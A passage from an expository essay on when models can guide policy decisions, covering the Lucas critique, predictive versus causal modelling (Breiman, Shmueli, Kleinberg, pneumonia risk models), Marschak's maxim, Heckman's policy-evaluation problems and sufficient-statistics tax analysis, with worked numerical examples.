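where K is the number of months ahead, both sums run over s from 0 to K − 1, e is the planned policy surprise in each month, measured in standard deviations of past surprises, and C(s) is the effect of a one-unit surprise s months later. The top of the fraction is the projected effect of the plan. The bottom is the typical size of the effects that ordinary surprises produce over the same period. Leeper and Zha called an intervention *modest* if Z stays well short of 2 in either direction for the variables of interest, since the public then has no reason to suspect a new policy.

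Suppose a one-unit surprise permanently raises prices by one unit, so that every C(s) is 1. A surprise of two thirds of a standard deviation in each of 48 months gives Z = 32/√48, or 4.6. One surprise of that size is not unusual, but 48 in a row would hardly ever occur under the old policy. Halving the size of each surprise lowers Z to 2.3.

Leeper and Zha then simulated an economy in which the central bank switches at random between money growth of about 3 and 13 per cent a year. The public sees the money supply but has to infer which policy is in force. After 48 months of small surprises, people's confidence that the low-growth policy still held had fallen from 98 per cent to 4, and this change in beliefs cancelled the entire increase in output that a fitted model would have predicted. When the bank delivered the same total in four very large monthly surprises, people briefly became almost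 certain that policy had changed, then returned to their old beliefs. Four years later the effects of changed expectations were negligible, so the persistence of the surprises did more harm to the fitted model's predictions than their size.

A high Z is a warning that the fitted model may fail, but the model can still be accurate. Leeper and Zha based the two policies on American data, with money growth of 6.4 and 9.4 per cent. The 48 small surprises still gave a Z above 3 for output, but beliefs did not change and the fitted model stayed accurate.

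They applied the criterion to decisions the Fed faced in September 1990, when its interest rate was 8.2 per cent. Holding the rate there for four years would have required ever larger departures from the Fed's usual behaviour as the economy changed, and Z for output was −7.1. Raising the rate to 8.7 per cent in October and 8.95 for the next three months was a small enough change for the fitted model, with no Z beyond 1.5, but its predicted effects were still large. The model's estimated chance of a recession in 1991 was 53 per cent under this tighter policy, compared with 27 per cent under the path the Fed actually took. The estimated chance of inflation staying below 5.5 per cent in 1992 and 1993 was 57 per cent, compared with 36.

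The forecaster computes Z with the model whose reliability is in doubt, and Leeper and Zha admitted that the criterion can mislead if people already doubt that the current policy will last. It also compares a plan only with the central bank's past behaviour, so many useful plans will fail it. For example, *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* computed the best interest-rate path for the United States over eight quarters from the start of 2006. Following that path through surprises alone would have required large shocks quarter after quarter, which the public would probably have come to expect.

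### Building a new rule from old surprises

If a central bank plans to follow a new rule for years, it can't assume people won't notice. In *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?*, McKay and Wolf (2023) proved that fitted responses can still be enough to predict the rule's effects if they cover several kinds of policy news, such as a surprise about today's interest rate and an announcement today about next quarter's rate.

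Suppose an oil shock will raise inflation by 2.25 points this quarter and 1 point next quarter if the interest rate stays put, after which its effects end. Past data show that a surprise one-point rise in the rate lowers inflation by 0.5 this quarter and does nothing afterwards. News of a one-point rise next quarter lowers inflation by 1.25 now and by 0.5 when the rise comes. (The numbers are invented, but they come from a small model of the type McKay and Wolf used as an illustration.) What would happen if the bank always raised the rate by two points for each point of inflation? Call the rate rise a this quarter and b next quarter. The rule requires

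a = 2(2.25 − 0.5a − 1.25b)

b = 2(1 − 0.5b)

so a and b are both 1, and inflation is 0.5 in both quarters. Nobody needed to know how households and firms make their decisions. Those decisions depend on the interest rates people expect, and it doesn't matter whether a rule or a set of well-chosen announcements produced the expectations.

An older method, by Sims and Zha, uses only the first kind of surprise and applies a new one each quarter. The rule holds in every quarter of the calculation, but the public never expects the next quarter's rise, so only today's rate can hold inflation down today. The method gives a rate rise of 2.25 and inflation of 1.125 this quarter, both more than double the correct values.

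The proof requires effects to be proportional to the size of the policy change. It therefore works for comparing ways to smooth booms and slumps, but probably not for a change in the inflation target. Policy must also affect people only through the current and expected path of the interest rate, or whatever instrument the government controls. Most modern business-cycle models satisfy this condition, but Lucas's Phillips curve economy doesn't. Sellers in that economy infer less from a high price when policy is erratic, so the rule also affects them by changing what they can learn from prices. The calculation also assumes that the public fully understands the new rule from the first day.

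The hardest requirement to meet is the data, because evaluating a rule that governs interest rates for five years takes data on news about every quarter of that period, which nobody has. McKay and Wolf had two well-known series of American policy surprises, one short-lived and one more gradual. For each new rule, they chose the mix of the two that came closest to satisfying it, and used that mix to estimate how the economy would have responded to a technology shock that depresses investment. This worked well for a rule that reacts to inflation and output, and for one that targets total spending. It failed for a rule that fixes the interest rate, because even in the closest mix the rate fell too far. They noted that the approximations were good partly because the effects of the shock faded quickly.

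Later work has reduced some of these demands. Caravello, McKay and Wolf (2024), in *Evaluating Policy Counterfactuals*, showed that an economist can evaluate a policy counterfactual without identifying the shocks that hit the economy, by using good forecasts based on a large set of information and the estimated responses to policy surprises. Martin Beraja's alternative method needs less evidence on policy news but stronger assumptions about which variables enter which equations. *A Note on the Identification Step* (2026) re-examines that method and corrects an example in which the central bank stops reacting to output. The immediate response of output to a demand shock rises from 1.70 to 3.51, not to the 5.32 that Beraja printed. His demonstration that two models can match under the old rule and differ under the new one still holds.

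Estimation error remains a problem even when the critique doesn't apply. Economists usually treat their estimated responses as exact when they work out the best policy. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* compared this practice with a method that allows for the uncertainty, by how far each fell short of the best possible path. The typical shortfall from treating the estimates as exact was almost eight times the other method's when the bank acted by surprise, and three times when it announced its plans.

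Caravello, McKay and Wolf (2026) explain in *Evaluating Monetary Policy Counterfactuals* that existing estimates mostly concern policy surprises that move short-term interest rates. These estimates are enough to evaluate changes in near-term policy. For more persistent changes, an economist also needs a structural model, but only to extrapolate from the estimated responses to past surprises.

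## When is predictive accuracy all that a decision needs?

An accurate forecast is enough for deciding whether to take an umbrella, even if the model behind it has the physics wrong, because the decision doesn't affect the weather. A central bank also has to ask whether its forecasts will remain accurate after it acts, because its decisions change inflation. Many public decisions are more like the umbrella decision, and there are serious arguments for judging the models behind them purely by how well they predict.

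### The case for judging models by their predictions

Milton Friedman's *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953) is the classic case in economics for evaluating theories by their predictions. Friedman thought that economic theory should make "correct predictions about the consequences of any change in circumstances", and that a theory should be judged by how precise and wide-ranging its predictions are and how well they agree with experience. He didn't think unrealistic assumptions counted against it. For example, we can predict an expert billiard player's shots by supposing that the player calculates them from the equations of motion. No player does this, but one who couldn't reach much the same result wouldn't be an expert.

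Friedman's standard is stricter than predictive accuracy because it covers changes in circumstances. If a billiard table gets a slower cloth, equations updated with the new friction will predict perfect shots immediately, but the real player will miss for a while. Accurate predictions on familiar tables don't test whether the equations still predict the player's shots after such a change. Lucas was in effect holding economists to Friedman's standard.

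Leo Breiman, a statistician who had spent thirteen years as a consultant, defended predictive accuracy as a way to judge models in *Statistical Modeling* (Breiman, 2001). He estimated that 98 per cent of statisticians assume a formula for how nature produced the data and then estimate its parameters. The other 2 per cent, including him, treat nature as a black box and look for any algorithm that predicts well. For them, he wrote, "predictive accuracy on test sets is the criterion for how good the model is", where a test set is data that the modeller holds back while fitting the model.

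Breiman argued that if the assumed formula describes nature poorly, the conclusions apply only to the formula, and the usual checks rarely reveal the problem. When he simulated data with seven inputs and a curved relationship, standard tests did not reject a straight line until the curvature was extreme. Algorithms also predicted better. On a data set of letters of the alphabet, a single decision tree misclassified 12.4 per cent of cases, while a random forest, in which many trees vote, misclassified 3.4 per cent. In one consulting job, Breiman had to detect chlorine in chemical compounds from their mass spectra, so that a regulator could find toxic ones without paying chemists to examine each spectrum. His decision tree was right 95 per cent of the time. Accurate prediction was enough for this job because nobody planned to change the spectra.

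Breiman noticed that a data set usually supports many models about equally well. With 30 candidate variables there are about 140,000 ways to choose five, and many of the five-variable equations have errors within 1 per cent of the best one while using different variables. He took this as a warning against inferring nature's mechanism from any one of them. It is also a reason not to choose a model for its accuracy and then change a variable because the model includes it.

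The theory behind Breiman's approach assumes that all the data are independent draws from one fixed distribution, so a test set measures accuracy only within a single regime. In *Causally Colored Reflections on Leo Breiman's "Statistical Modeling"* (2020), Judea Pearl, who developed much of the formal theory of cause and effect, was unhappy with Breiman's emphasis on prediction. He concluded that both of Breiman's modeling cultures only describe data, one with interpretable models and the other with uninterpretable ones. He was willing to let uninterpretable algorithms make the predictions if a causal model determined what they should estimate.

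### Why a false model can forecast better

Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, showed that even a researcher who knows the true equation may forecast better with a false one. Suppose a researcher estimates a model from a sample and uses it to predict a new case. The expected squared error has three parts:

expected error = noise variance + bias² + estimation variance

Prediction error comes from noise, bias and estimation variance. Noise is the variation that would remain even with the true equation and exact parameters. Bias is the gap between the truth and the model's average prediction over many samples. Estimation variance arises because each sample gives slightly different parameter values. Someone who wants to explain tries to remove the bias, while a forecaster wants the smallest total error and may accept some bias to reduce estimation variance.

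For a linear equation there is an exact condition. Suppose the outcome depends on some variables X₁ and on q further variables X₂ with coefficients β₂, and that the noise has variance σ². Leaving out X₂ makes predictions more accurate, on average over cases like those in the sample, if

qσ² > β₂ᵀX₂ᵀ(I − H₁)X₂β₂

The left side is the estimation variance saved by estimating q fewer coefficients. The right side is the squared bias from leaving the variables out, and the matrix I − H₁ removes the part of X₂ that can be predicted linearly from X₁. With one omitted variable, the condition becomes σ² > β₂²S, where S is the part of that variable's sum of squares that the other variables don't explain. The standard error of its estimated coefficient is σ/√S, so a forecaster should drop a variable when its true coefficient is smaller in absolute value than that standard error.

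Suppose a café has recorded its soup sales for 30 days. Sales depend on the temperature and the price, and each extra euro on the price reduces sales by 4 bowls a day. Everything else adds noise with a standard deviation of 10 bowls. The owner has hardly varied the price, which has typically been 30 cents above or below the price you would expect from the weather. Then σ² is 100, S is 30 × 0.3², or 2.7, and β₂²S is 4² × 2.7, or about 43. Leaving price out of the model lowers the expected squared error slightly, from 110 to 108.1, even though price does affect sales.

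An owner deciding how much soup to cook should use the shorter equation. If the owner is considering a €3 price increase, however, that equation predicts no loss of sales, when the café would lose 12 bowls a day. The true equation, estimated from the same 30 days, isn't much help either. The standard error of the price effect is 6.1 bowls per euro, so there is about a one in four chance that the estimate will show sales rising with price. With another 40 days of similar records, the true equation would begin to forecast slightly better than the shorter one. The owner would learn far more about the price effect by setting the price at random €1.50 above or below normal for 30 days, which would cut the standard error to about 1.2.

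According to Shmueli, a false model can predict better than the true one when the data are noisy, the omitted effects are small, the predictors move together, the sample is small or the variables barely vary. Social scientists and governments routinely work in these conditions. Researchers also wrongly assume that a model which explains well must predict well. Shmueli and Otto Koppius searched 1,072 papers from two leading information systems journals and found 52 with predictive claims, of which only seven had built or tested their predictions properly.

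Machine learning automates the exchange of bias for variance. As Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015) explain in *Prediction Policy Problems*, an ordinary regression picks the function f that minimises the squared errors in the sample, while a machine learning method typically minimises

Σ (y − f(x))² + λR(f)

where the penalty R is larger for functions that vary more from sample to sample, such as those with big coefficients. To set λ, the algorithm hides part of the data, fits the rest with several values of λ, and keeps the value that predicts the hidden part best. Kleinberg and colleagues warn that the coefficients which come out of this carry no very useful guarantees, because the method was tuned to get the predictions right.

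### Umbrellas and rain dances

Kleinberg and colleagues asked when a policy maker can ignore those coefficients. Let Y be an outcome such as rain, X₀ the policy maker's action, and π the payoff, which depends on both. The effect of a little more X₀ on the payoff is

dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y)(∂Y/∂X₀)

An umbrella has no effect on rain, so ∂Y/∂X₀ is zero and only the first term remains. That term depends on how much it rains, so a forecast is useful. A rain dance has no value apart from any rain it causes, so the first term is zero and the decision depends only on whether dancing causes rain, which you could not learn from even a perfect weather forecast.

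One forecast can serve both kinds of decision. In the mid-1970s Breiman worked on a project to predict ozone in Los Angeles 12 hours ahead from more than 450 weather variables. At the highest alert level, officials kept children off playgrounds and told government workers not to drive to work. Keeping children indoors is like taking an umbrella, because it doesn't affect the ozone. The driving ban is like a rain dance, though one with sound chemistry behind it, since most of the ozone came from car exhausts. Breiman's team could concentrate on the weather because traffic at a given hour varied by only a few per cent from one weekday to the next. For the same reason their data could not have shown how much ozone a driving ban would prevent. (The project failed anyway, because it gave too many false alarms.)

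Kleinberg and colleagues' main example is hip and knee replacement. About 500,000 people on Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people, have one each year, at roughly $15,000 each. Recovery takes months, so the operation is futile for someone who dies soon afterwards. Of 98,090 patients who had the surgery in 2010, 1.4 per cent died within a month and another 4.2 per cent within the year, which is about the normal death rate for people on Medicare, so the surgery doesn't look wasteful on average. To predict which patients would die in months 1 to 12, the researchers used 3,305 facts from earlier insurance claims, fitting their model to 65,395 patients and testing it on the other 32,695.

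Among the 1 per cent with the highest predicted risk, 43.5 per cent died in that period. (The researchers' text gives 56 per cent, but the 43.5 in their table fits better with their statement that this group accounts for a tenth of all futile operations.) They calculated that giving the riskiest tenth of operations to eligible patients of middling risk instead would avoid 10,512 futile operations a year and free $158 million for people who would benefit. It would also postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have lived, or between three and four for each futile operation avoided.

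This is an umbrella problem only if the surgery doesn't affect who dies. Kleinberg and colleagues left out deaths in the first month because the operation may have caused some of them. They also checked whether the riskiest patients might gain most from surgery, and found no significant difference in how often they had seen doctors about their joints or had physiotherapy or injections. They acknowledge that some operations were not elective, for example after a fracture, and refusing those could well affect survival. The simulation also applies a model fitted to people who had surgery to people who didn't. If surgeons turned some of those people down because of frailty that insurance claims don't record, their true risk is higher than the model predicts.

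Missing outcomes are a bigger obstacle in bail decisions. American judges decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, and the law requires them to base this on what the defendant would do if released. Nobody can observe this for defendants whom judges jailed. If judges release the less threatening of two people with the same record, a model trained on released defendants will underestimate the danger from the others. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues still estimated that using a machine's predictions could reduce every category of crime while lowering the percentage of African-Americans and Hispanics in jail. They attributed part of the judges' difficulty to treating noise as a signal. They also stressed that such gains depend on unbiased estimates of what would have happened under the decisions judges did not make.

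*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan, 2024) gives more recent support for prediction. They calculated the benefit per dollar of net government spending for algorithms in regulation, criminal justice, medicine and education. The ratio was infinite in each case because the algorithm produced large benefits at no net cost. They concluded that governments should pay for more development and careful evaluation, but did not recommend adopting all these algorithms at once.

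### Why asthma seemed to protect patients from pneumonia

Accuracy can mislead even if nobody adapts to the model. In the mid-1990s a large project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) recount the episode in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. The most accurate models were neural networks. On one data set they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. (AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived.)

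Another method in the project produced readable rules, one of which was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma are less likely to die. The pattern in the data was real. Doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, so hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which was so effective that they died less often than other patients. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* adds that people with asthma probably pay more attention to their breathing and seek help sooner. If a hospital had used the prediction to send these patients home, they would have lost the care that lowered their death rate.

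No test set from the same hospitals could have exposed this, because asthma patients in the test set had also received intensive care. The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the asthma pattern too. They could have corrected that, but they couldn't see what else the networks had learned. If pregnant women had also received aggressive treatment, for example, a network might have rated them as safe to send home. So the researchers chose logistic regression, which had learned the same pattern but has a weight for asthma that they could see and change.

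Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a newer kind of readable model to data on 14,199 of the patients. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly better than a random forest's 0.846, so Breiman's conflict between accuracy and simplicity mostly disappeared in this case. The model still showed the asthma pattern. It also assigned lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and the researchers suspected the same cause. A doctor can edit such a model so that asthma raises the predicted risk. The edited model will presumably fit the old records slightly worse, but it is the better guide to who needs a hospital bed. The unedited model is still the right choice for a hospital that only wants to estimate how many of its pneumonia patients will die next winter under its current practice.

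### Models that stay accurate while they do harm

A hospital may not notice such a mistake once it starts using the model, because the predictions can appear to improve. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) showed this in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*.

In a hypothetical example, a medical centre wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer dying cancer patients because of its side effects. It treats only the patients whom a model expects to live longest, which means those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre now treats patients who gain nothing and refuses those who would have benefited.

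Suppose, using invented figures, that half the patients have slow-growing tumours and half have fast-growing ones. Of those with slow-growing tumours, 70 per cent survive six months with or without treatment. Of those with fast-growing tumours, 40 per cent survive six months if treated and 20 per cent if not. When everyone received radiotherapy, the model's AUC for survival was 0.65. The new policy halves six-month survival among patients with fast-growing tumours, yet the model now separates survivors from the rest better, with an AUC of 0.75.

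A model's accuracy can also fall when decisions based on it help people. Suppose a model flags half of a population as having a 20 per cent risk of a heart attack, against 5 per cent for the rest, and doctors give the flagged half a drug that halves their risk. The AUC drops from 0.67 to 0.59 because the drug works. If a hospital withdrew the model for poor performance, its patients would be worse off.

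Checking calibration is more informative. A model is calibrated if, for example, 40 per cent of the patients it gives a 40 per cent chance of survival do survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that if a model is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it to choose treatments, it has been useless for that purpose. Either nobody's treatment changed, or it changed only for patients for whom the treatment makes no difference. In the radiotherapy example, if 20 per cent of patients survived where the model predicted 40, the centre would at least know that something had changed.

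Their proofs cover a simple setting, with one yes-or-no feature and doctors who had previously treated everybody or nobody, but the problem isn't limited to invented cases. Doctors use prognostic scores in small cell lung cancer to spare patients with a poor outlook from treatment they expect to be futile. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also found that American and European regulators' plans for monitoring medical AI concentrate on predictive performance. The researchers would prefer a trial that gives the model to some care-givers, chosen at random, and compares how both groups' patients fare.

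### Predicting what happens after a change

*Integrating explanation and prediction in computational social science* (Hofman, Watts and colleagues, 2021) tried to combine Breiman's and Shmueli's distinctions in one scheme. The scheme classifies research by whether it focuses on particular causes or on predicting outcomes, and by whether it stays within one set of conditions or covers a change in those conditions.

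| | Conditions stay the same | Conditions change |
|---|---|---|
| Focus on particular features or effects | Descriptive modelling | Explanatory modelling |
| Focus on predicting outcomes | Predictive modelling | Integrative modelling |

Explanatory work can establish that a policy has an effect, but the effect may be too small to help much in predicting outcomes. Hofman and colleagues urged social scientists to do more integrative modelling, which means predicting outcomes in a situation nobody has yet observed, whether it arises naturally or from a policy change, and then checking the predictions. The scheme is useful mainly for classifying the pneumonia model, which its makers had tested as a predictive model but meant to use as an integrative one.

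Northcott (2017), in *When are Purely Predictive Models Best?*, argued that a theory explains real events only if it succeeds empirically. He thought that models derived from theory fail at this in much of social science, so preferring them for their insight yields neither prediction nor explanation. His main example was the 2012 American presidential election. Several forecasters who combined opinion polls picked the winner in all 50 states and Washington DC, and predicted Barack Obama's share of the vote to within a few tenths of a percentage point. The best models built on causes such as economic growth typically miss the incumbent party's share by 2 to 3 percentage points. One of the most successful of these even includes the president's approval rating, which is itself a poll result.

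Northcott conceded that purely predictive models are hard to generalise and to use for counterfactuals. An average of polls can show a campaign manager which states are close, but not how many votes another week of advertising would win there. Polls also depend on stable conditions, since pollsters reweight their samples using assumptions about who will turn out. Northcott blamed this reweighting for the polling errors in the British elections of 2015 and 2017. In *Prediction, history and political science*, he argued that causes in politics are so fragile that successful explanations usually cover only one or a few cases. If he is right, a theory that has never predicted anything is a poor basis for an untried policy, but it doesn't follow that a model that forecasts well under the old conditions is a better one.

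### A test for a given decision

A forecast usually contains an unstated condition. The pneumonia model estimated the chance that a patient would die *if doctors went on treating such patients as they had before*. Anyone who wants to act on a forecast can write out this condition and check each option against it. If no option would make the condition false, the forecast is enough, and the most accurate model is the one to use. If an option would make it false, the forecast doesn't show what that option would lead to, and the decision also needs an estimate of the option's effect. *A scoping review of causal methods enabling predictions under hypothetical interventions* (Lin, Sperrin and colleagues, 2020) finds that ordinary prediction models are acceptable for many uses, but that models meant to support decisions often need this further estimate. The estimate can be easy to get. A judge who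 jails a defendant knows fairly well how that will affect the chance of a crime on the street, so predicting what the defendant would do if released is most of the problem. The economist Jacob Marschak similarly held that a decision maker needs to know only as much of the underlying structure as the decision requires.

A forecast that passes this test can still lead to a bad decision. The decision maker also has to know what the action is worth to the people it affects, which is why Kleinberg and colleagues checked whether the riskiest surgical patients had the worst joints. The data have to include people like those the decision is about, which the bail records did not. And people must not change their behaviour because of the forecast, as restaurants might if they learned how a health inspector's algorithm chose which ones to inspect.

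A phone assistant recorded a user ordering pasta on 73 of 100 evenings, and its forecast is conditional on the app listing pasta first. A restaurant can rely on the 73 per cent when deciding how much pasta to cook for this user, because that decision doesn't change the list. The assistant can't rely on it when deciding whether to list soup first, because changing the list could change what the user orders.

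## Which parts of a model have to stay fixed for a given decision?

No model of human behaviour would hold under every possible change, but a model used for a decision only has to hold under the changes being considered. A café owner who is thinking of raising the price of soup needs a good estimate of how customers respond to prices, but that estimate doesn't have to hold if the café moves to another city.

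The word "structural" originally allowed the fixed parts of a model to differ between decisions. *Building Bridges Between Structural and Program Evaluation Approaches to Evaluating Policy* (Heckman, 2010) credits Leonid Hurwicz (1962) with the clearest statement of the idea that a relation is structural only for a given class of interventions. For example, a relation may be structural for a small change in a tax rate but not for abolishing the tax.

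### Invariance has degrees

The philosopher James Woodward came to a similar view by asking what makes a good explanation. Woodward (2000) judged true generalisations by their invariance, which "comes in gradations or degrees", instead of dividing them, as the traditional account does, into laws of nature, which explain things, and accidents, which don't. Hitchcock and Woodward give the example of an equation that predicts a plant's height from the water and fertiliser it receives. It holds over a narrower range of conditions than the fundamental laws of physics, and would presumably fail if the gardener flooded the bed. It still explains something, because it describes how the height depends on what the gardener does.

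Relations can't always be ranked by how invariant they are. In the toy car, engine wear changes k but not c, while new tyres change c but not k, so neither is more invariant than the other. Which of last year's values a mechanic can reuse depends on which part of the car has changed.

Woodward also uses "intervention" more strictly than economists usually do. An intervention on one variable must come from outside the system, and any change in a second variable must happen entirely because the first one changed. Real policies seldom meet this standard. Lucas's investment tax credit, for instance, can change firms' expectations as well as the price of a machine. A government that treats the credit as only a price cut will apply the wrong estimate, even if it has measured firms' response to ordinary price cuts perfectly. Before asking whether a fitted relation will hold, the government has to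 list everything its policy changes.

### A firm that doesn't need to know its demand curve

In 1953 Jacob Marschak asked how much of a model's structure a decision maker has to know. An example in his manner has a firm that is the only seller of some product. If it sells q units, the price is p = 10 − q. Production costs nothing, and the government takes a tax of 2 on each unit. The firm's profit is then

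(10 − q)q − 2q = 8q − q²

The firm's manager doesn't know any of this, but has tried selling 2, 3 and 5 units and recorded profits of 12, 15 and 15. The quadratic through those points, 8q − q², peaks at 4 units with a profit of 16, which is the true maximum. The 8 is the 10 from the demand curve minus the 2 from the tax, but the manager has no reason to separate them.

Now the government raises the tax to 4, and the true profit curve becomes 6q − q². The old curve still peaks at 4 units and predicts a profit of 16, but selling 4 units now yields only 8. The best choice is 3 units, for a profit of 9. The old curve's forecast is twice the actual profit, but following it costs the firm only 1 because profit changes slowly near its peak. The profit lost by relying on the old curve grows with the square of the tax increase. At a tax of 8, the firm should sell 1 unit for a profit of 1, and a manager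 who kept selling 4 units would make a loss of 8.

The manager can avoid all of these losses without learning the demand curve. An extra tax of 2 per unit reduces profit by 2q, so subtracting 2q from the old profit curve gives the new one. This works if the manager knows the size of the tax increase and buyers' demand stays the same.

Many policy questions can be answered with combinations of structural parameters that stay the same under the policy, and these combinations are often much easier to identify than the separate parameters. Heckman named this principle *Marschak's maxim*. For the firm, the combination is the demand curve's intercept minus the cost per unit.

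A combination of parameters that is enough for one decision may not be enough for another. Suppose a second firm faces the demand curve p = 12 − q and has a cost of 2 per unit. Its profit under a tax of 2 is also 8q − q², so the two firms have identical profit records.

| | Demand 10 − q, no cost | Demand 12 − q, cost 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Price buyers pay when the tax is 2 per unit | 6 | 8 |
| Best output when the tax is 2 per unit | 4 | 4 |
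| Best output when the tax is 4 per unit | 3 | 3 |
| Best output when the tax is 25% of the price | 5 | 4.67 |

A manager who cares only about the tax per unit can ignore the difference between the firms. The difference matters if the government switches to a tax of 25 per cent of the price, because that tax shrinks revenue but not costs, and the manager has to know how much of the old curve came from each. Similarly, Heckman points out that an economist needs the demand curve but not the supply curve to find how an imposed price change affects buyers' welfare. He adds that Marschak discussed many decisions that require different amounts of structure, including some that require only the ratio of two parameters.

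### Three questions about a policy

Heckman (2008), in *Econometric Causality*, divides policy evaluation into three problems. The first is to find the effects of a past policy in the setting where it was carried out. The second is to forecast that policy's effects in a different setting, such as another group of people or another period. The third and most ambitious is to forecast the effects of a policy that has never been tried.

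Evaluating a past policy requires the least invariance, because the economist doesn't have to apply the result to another policy or setting. The economist still has to estimate what would have happened without the policy, usually from people it didn't cover. Suppose a town trains half of its unemployed residents, chosen at random, and compares their later employment with that of the other half. If the trained people take jobs that the others would have got, the comparison exaggerates the benefit. The statistician Donald Rubin explicitly assumed that one person's outcome doesn't depend on who else receives the treatment, and Heckman identifies this as part of Hurwicz's older invariance conditions.

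If a town repeats a training policy under the same conditions, it can forecast the effect by reading off what happened last time, which Heckman calls a table look-up exercise. If it has only tried four and eight weeks of training and wants to try six, it has to interpolate, which requires an assumption about how the effect changes between those lengths.

Applying a policy in a new setting requires more of the model to stay fixed, and the average effect is often the wrong quantity to transfer. Heckman's analysis of college attendance shows why. Each person would earn one amount with a degree and another without, and faces a cost of attending. People attend if they expect the gain in earnings to exceed the cost. Economists commonly assume that a change in tuition fees alters this cost but not what anyone would earn with or without a degree.

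Suppose a grant raises enrolment from 40 to 45 per cent, and a degree would raise lifetime earnings by €20,000 for the average person but by only €8,000 for the people the grant persuades. The grant changes what 5 people in 100 do, so it raises average lifetime earnings by 5 per cent of €8,000, or €400. An official who used the average gain would predict €1,000. In a region where few people go to college, different people may be on the edge of enrolling, so the €8,000 may not hold there. Following Marschak's maxim, the official could estimate the gain for people near that edge directly, without first working out everybody's earnings and costs.

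The assumption that the grant does not change earnings is plausible for a grant in one small town. If a whole country adopts the grant, employers will have many more graduates to choose from, and graduates' pay may fall. Heckman notes that this form of invariance rules out such wage effects and any effects that students have on one another.

Forecasting the effects of an untried policy requires invariant parameters and a link between the policy and something that has varied before. Marschak's example was a new tax on a commodity. Nobody has observed the tax, but buyers have faced different prices, and under a tax at rate τ the buyer pays P(1 + τ) when the producer receives P. An economist who knows the demand and supply curves can use this relation between the two prices to solve for the new price and quantity.

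The link can fail even when the economist has estimated both curves correctly. If shops add the tax only at the till and shoppers don't notice it, a 10 per cent tax won't have the effect of a 10 per cent price rise. Past prices may also have varied too little. Marschak assumed straight demand and supply lines, which a few observations determine everywhere, but if the real curves bend, past prices have to cover the range that the tax will produce. For some policies there may be no link at all. Heckman's example is a government that starts setting taxes at random in an economy that has never had that kind of uncertainty. He considers this forecasting problem intractable for any model based on past data.

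Linking two variables by assumption can let a model predict the effect of a change nobody has observed, as Cameron and Taber's study of college choice shows. Suppose that tuition fees have changed but graduates' expected earnings never have, so nobody can observe how a change in earnings would affect enrolment. If people compare expected gains with costs, a €1,000 rise in the gain should have the same effect as a €1,000 cut in fees. This assumes that people give a euro of gain the same weight as a euro of cost, which may not hold for students who can't borrow, since they have to pay fees now and will receive the extra earnings over decades.

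### The cost of a tax from one measured response

Economists have developed Marschak's idea furthest for taxes. When a tax makes people buy less of something, they lose the benefit of what they would have bought, and the government collects no revenue on those forgone purchases. A full structural model would calculate this loss from people's preferences for every good. The *sufficient statistics* approach, which Raj Chetty named in 2009, calculates it from people's measured response to taxes instead. Vansteenberghe describes it as the modern instance of Marschak's maxim, for policy changes near those already observed. The idea goes back at least to the nineteenth century, and Arnold Harberger popularised the measurement in 1964.

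Let t be the tax on each unit and q the quantity that people buy, and suppose that the price before tax doesn't change. The effect of a slightly higher tax on total welfare, W, is

dW/dt = t × dq/dt

Suppose a loaf of bread costs €2 to make and is taxed at 50 cents, and a city buys 10,000 loaves a day. The city raises the tax by one cent, and sales fall by 20 loaves a day. The formula gives a daily loss of about 0.50 × 20, or €10.

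People who keep buying pay about €100 more a day, but the government receives that money, so it cancels out for the city as a whole. Buyers had been willing to pay €2.50 but not €2.51 for the 20 loaves they no longer buy, so giving them up costs them almost nothing. The government, however, loses the 50 cents of tax it collected on each of those loaves. Kleven (2020), in *Sufficient Statistics Revisited*, states the general result that the welfare cost of a small tax reform equals the revenue the government loses because people change their behaviour.

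The city doesn't need to know whether people switched to rice, ate less or started baking. If it only wants to evaluate the one-cent rise it has already made, it doesn't even need to separate out the response. Kleven points out that comparing actual revenue with what revenue would have been if behaviour hadn't changed is enough. The response becomes useful when the city considers other taxes, and then the response has to stay fixed.

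Suppose the city wants to double the tax from 50 cents to €1. If sales keep falling by 20 loaves for each extra cent, adding up the small losses gives a cost of

½ × 2,000 × (1² − 0.5²) = €750 a day

where 2,000 is the fall in sales per euro of tax. But as bread gets dearer, more people may find it worthwhile to shop in the next town. If the response rises steadily from 20 loaves per cent at the old tax to 60 at the new one, the cost is about €1,580, more than double. The one-cent experiment could not have revealed this, because it measured the response at only one point. Over one cent the response hardly has time to change, so the formula is accurate there whatever the shape of the demand curve.

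Kleven shows that the approach can handle large reforms if economists also measure how the response changes with the tax rate. He doubts this will be practical, since economists already struggle to agree on the size of the response at a single tax rate. They usually assume instead that the response is the same size, in percentage terms, at every tax rate. This amounts to assuming a particular form for people's preferences, which the approach was meant to avoid. Kleven concludes that the versions economists can apply in practice are structural models too.

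The formula also assumes that the tax is the only thing that keeps the price above the cost of production. This is not true of the firm in the earlier example. With a tax of 2, it sells 4 units at a price of 6, and a small tax rise reduces output by half a unit for each unit of tax. The formula gives a loss of 2 × ½, or 1, per unit of tax. But the last unit was worth 6 to its buyer and cost nothing to make, so the true loss is 6 × ½, or 3. The corrected formula replaces the tax with the whole gap of 6. Using it requires measuring that gap, which Kleven thinks may be harder than measuring the response. For example, economists may agree on how much less top earners earn when taxes rise and still disagree about how much of the lost income came from useful work.

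A new policy, however small, can also differ too much in kind from the one under which the response was measured. The measured response is a reduced form, so Lucas's argument applies to it. A response measured under a permanent investment tax credit would mislead a government planning a temporary one of the same size.

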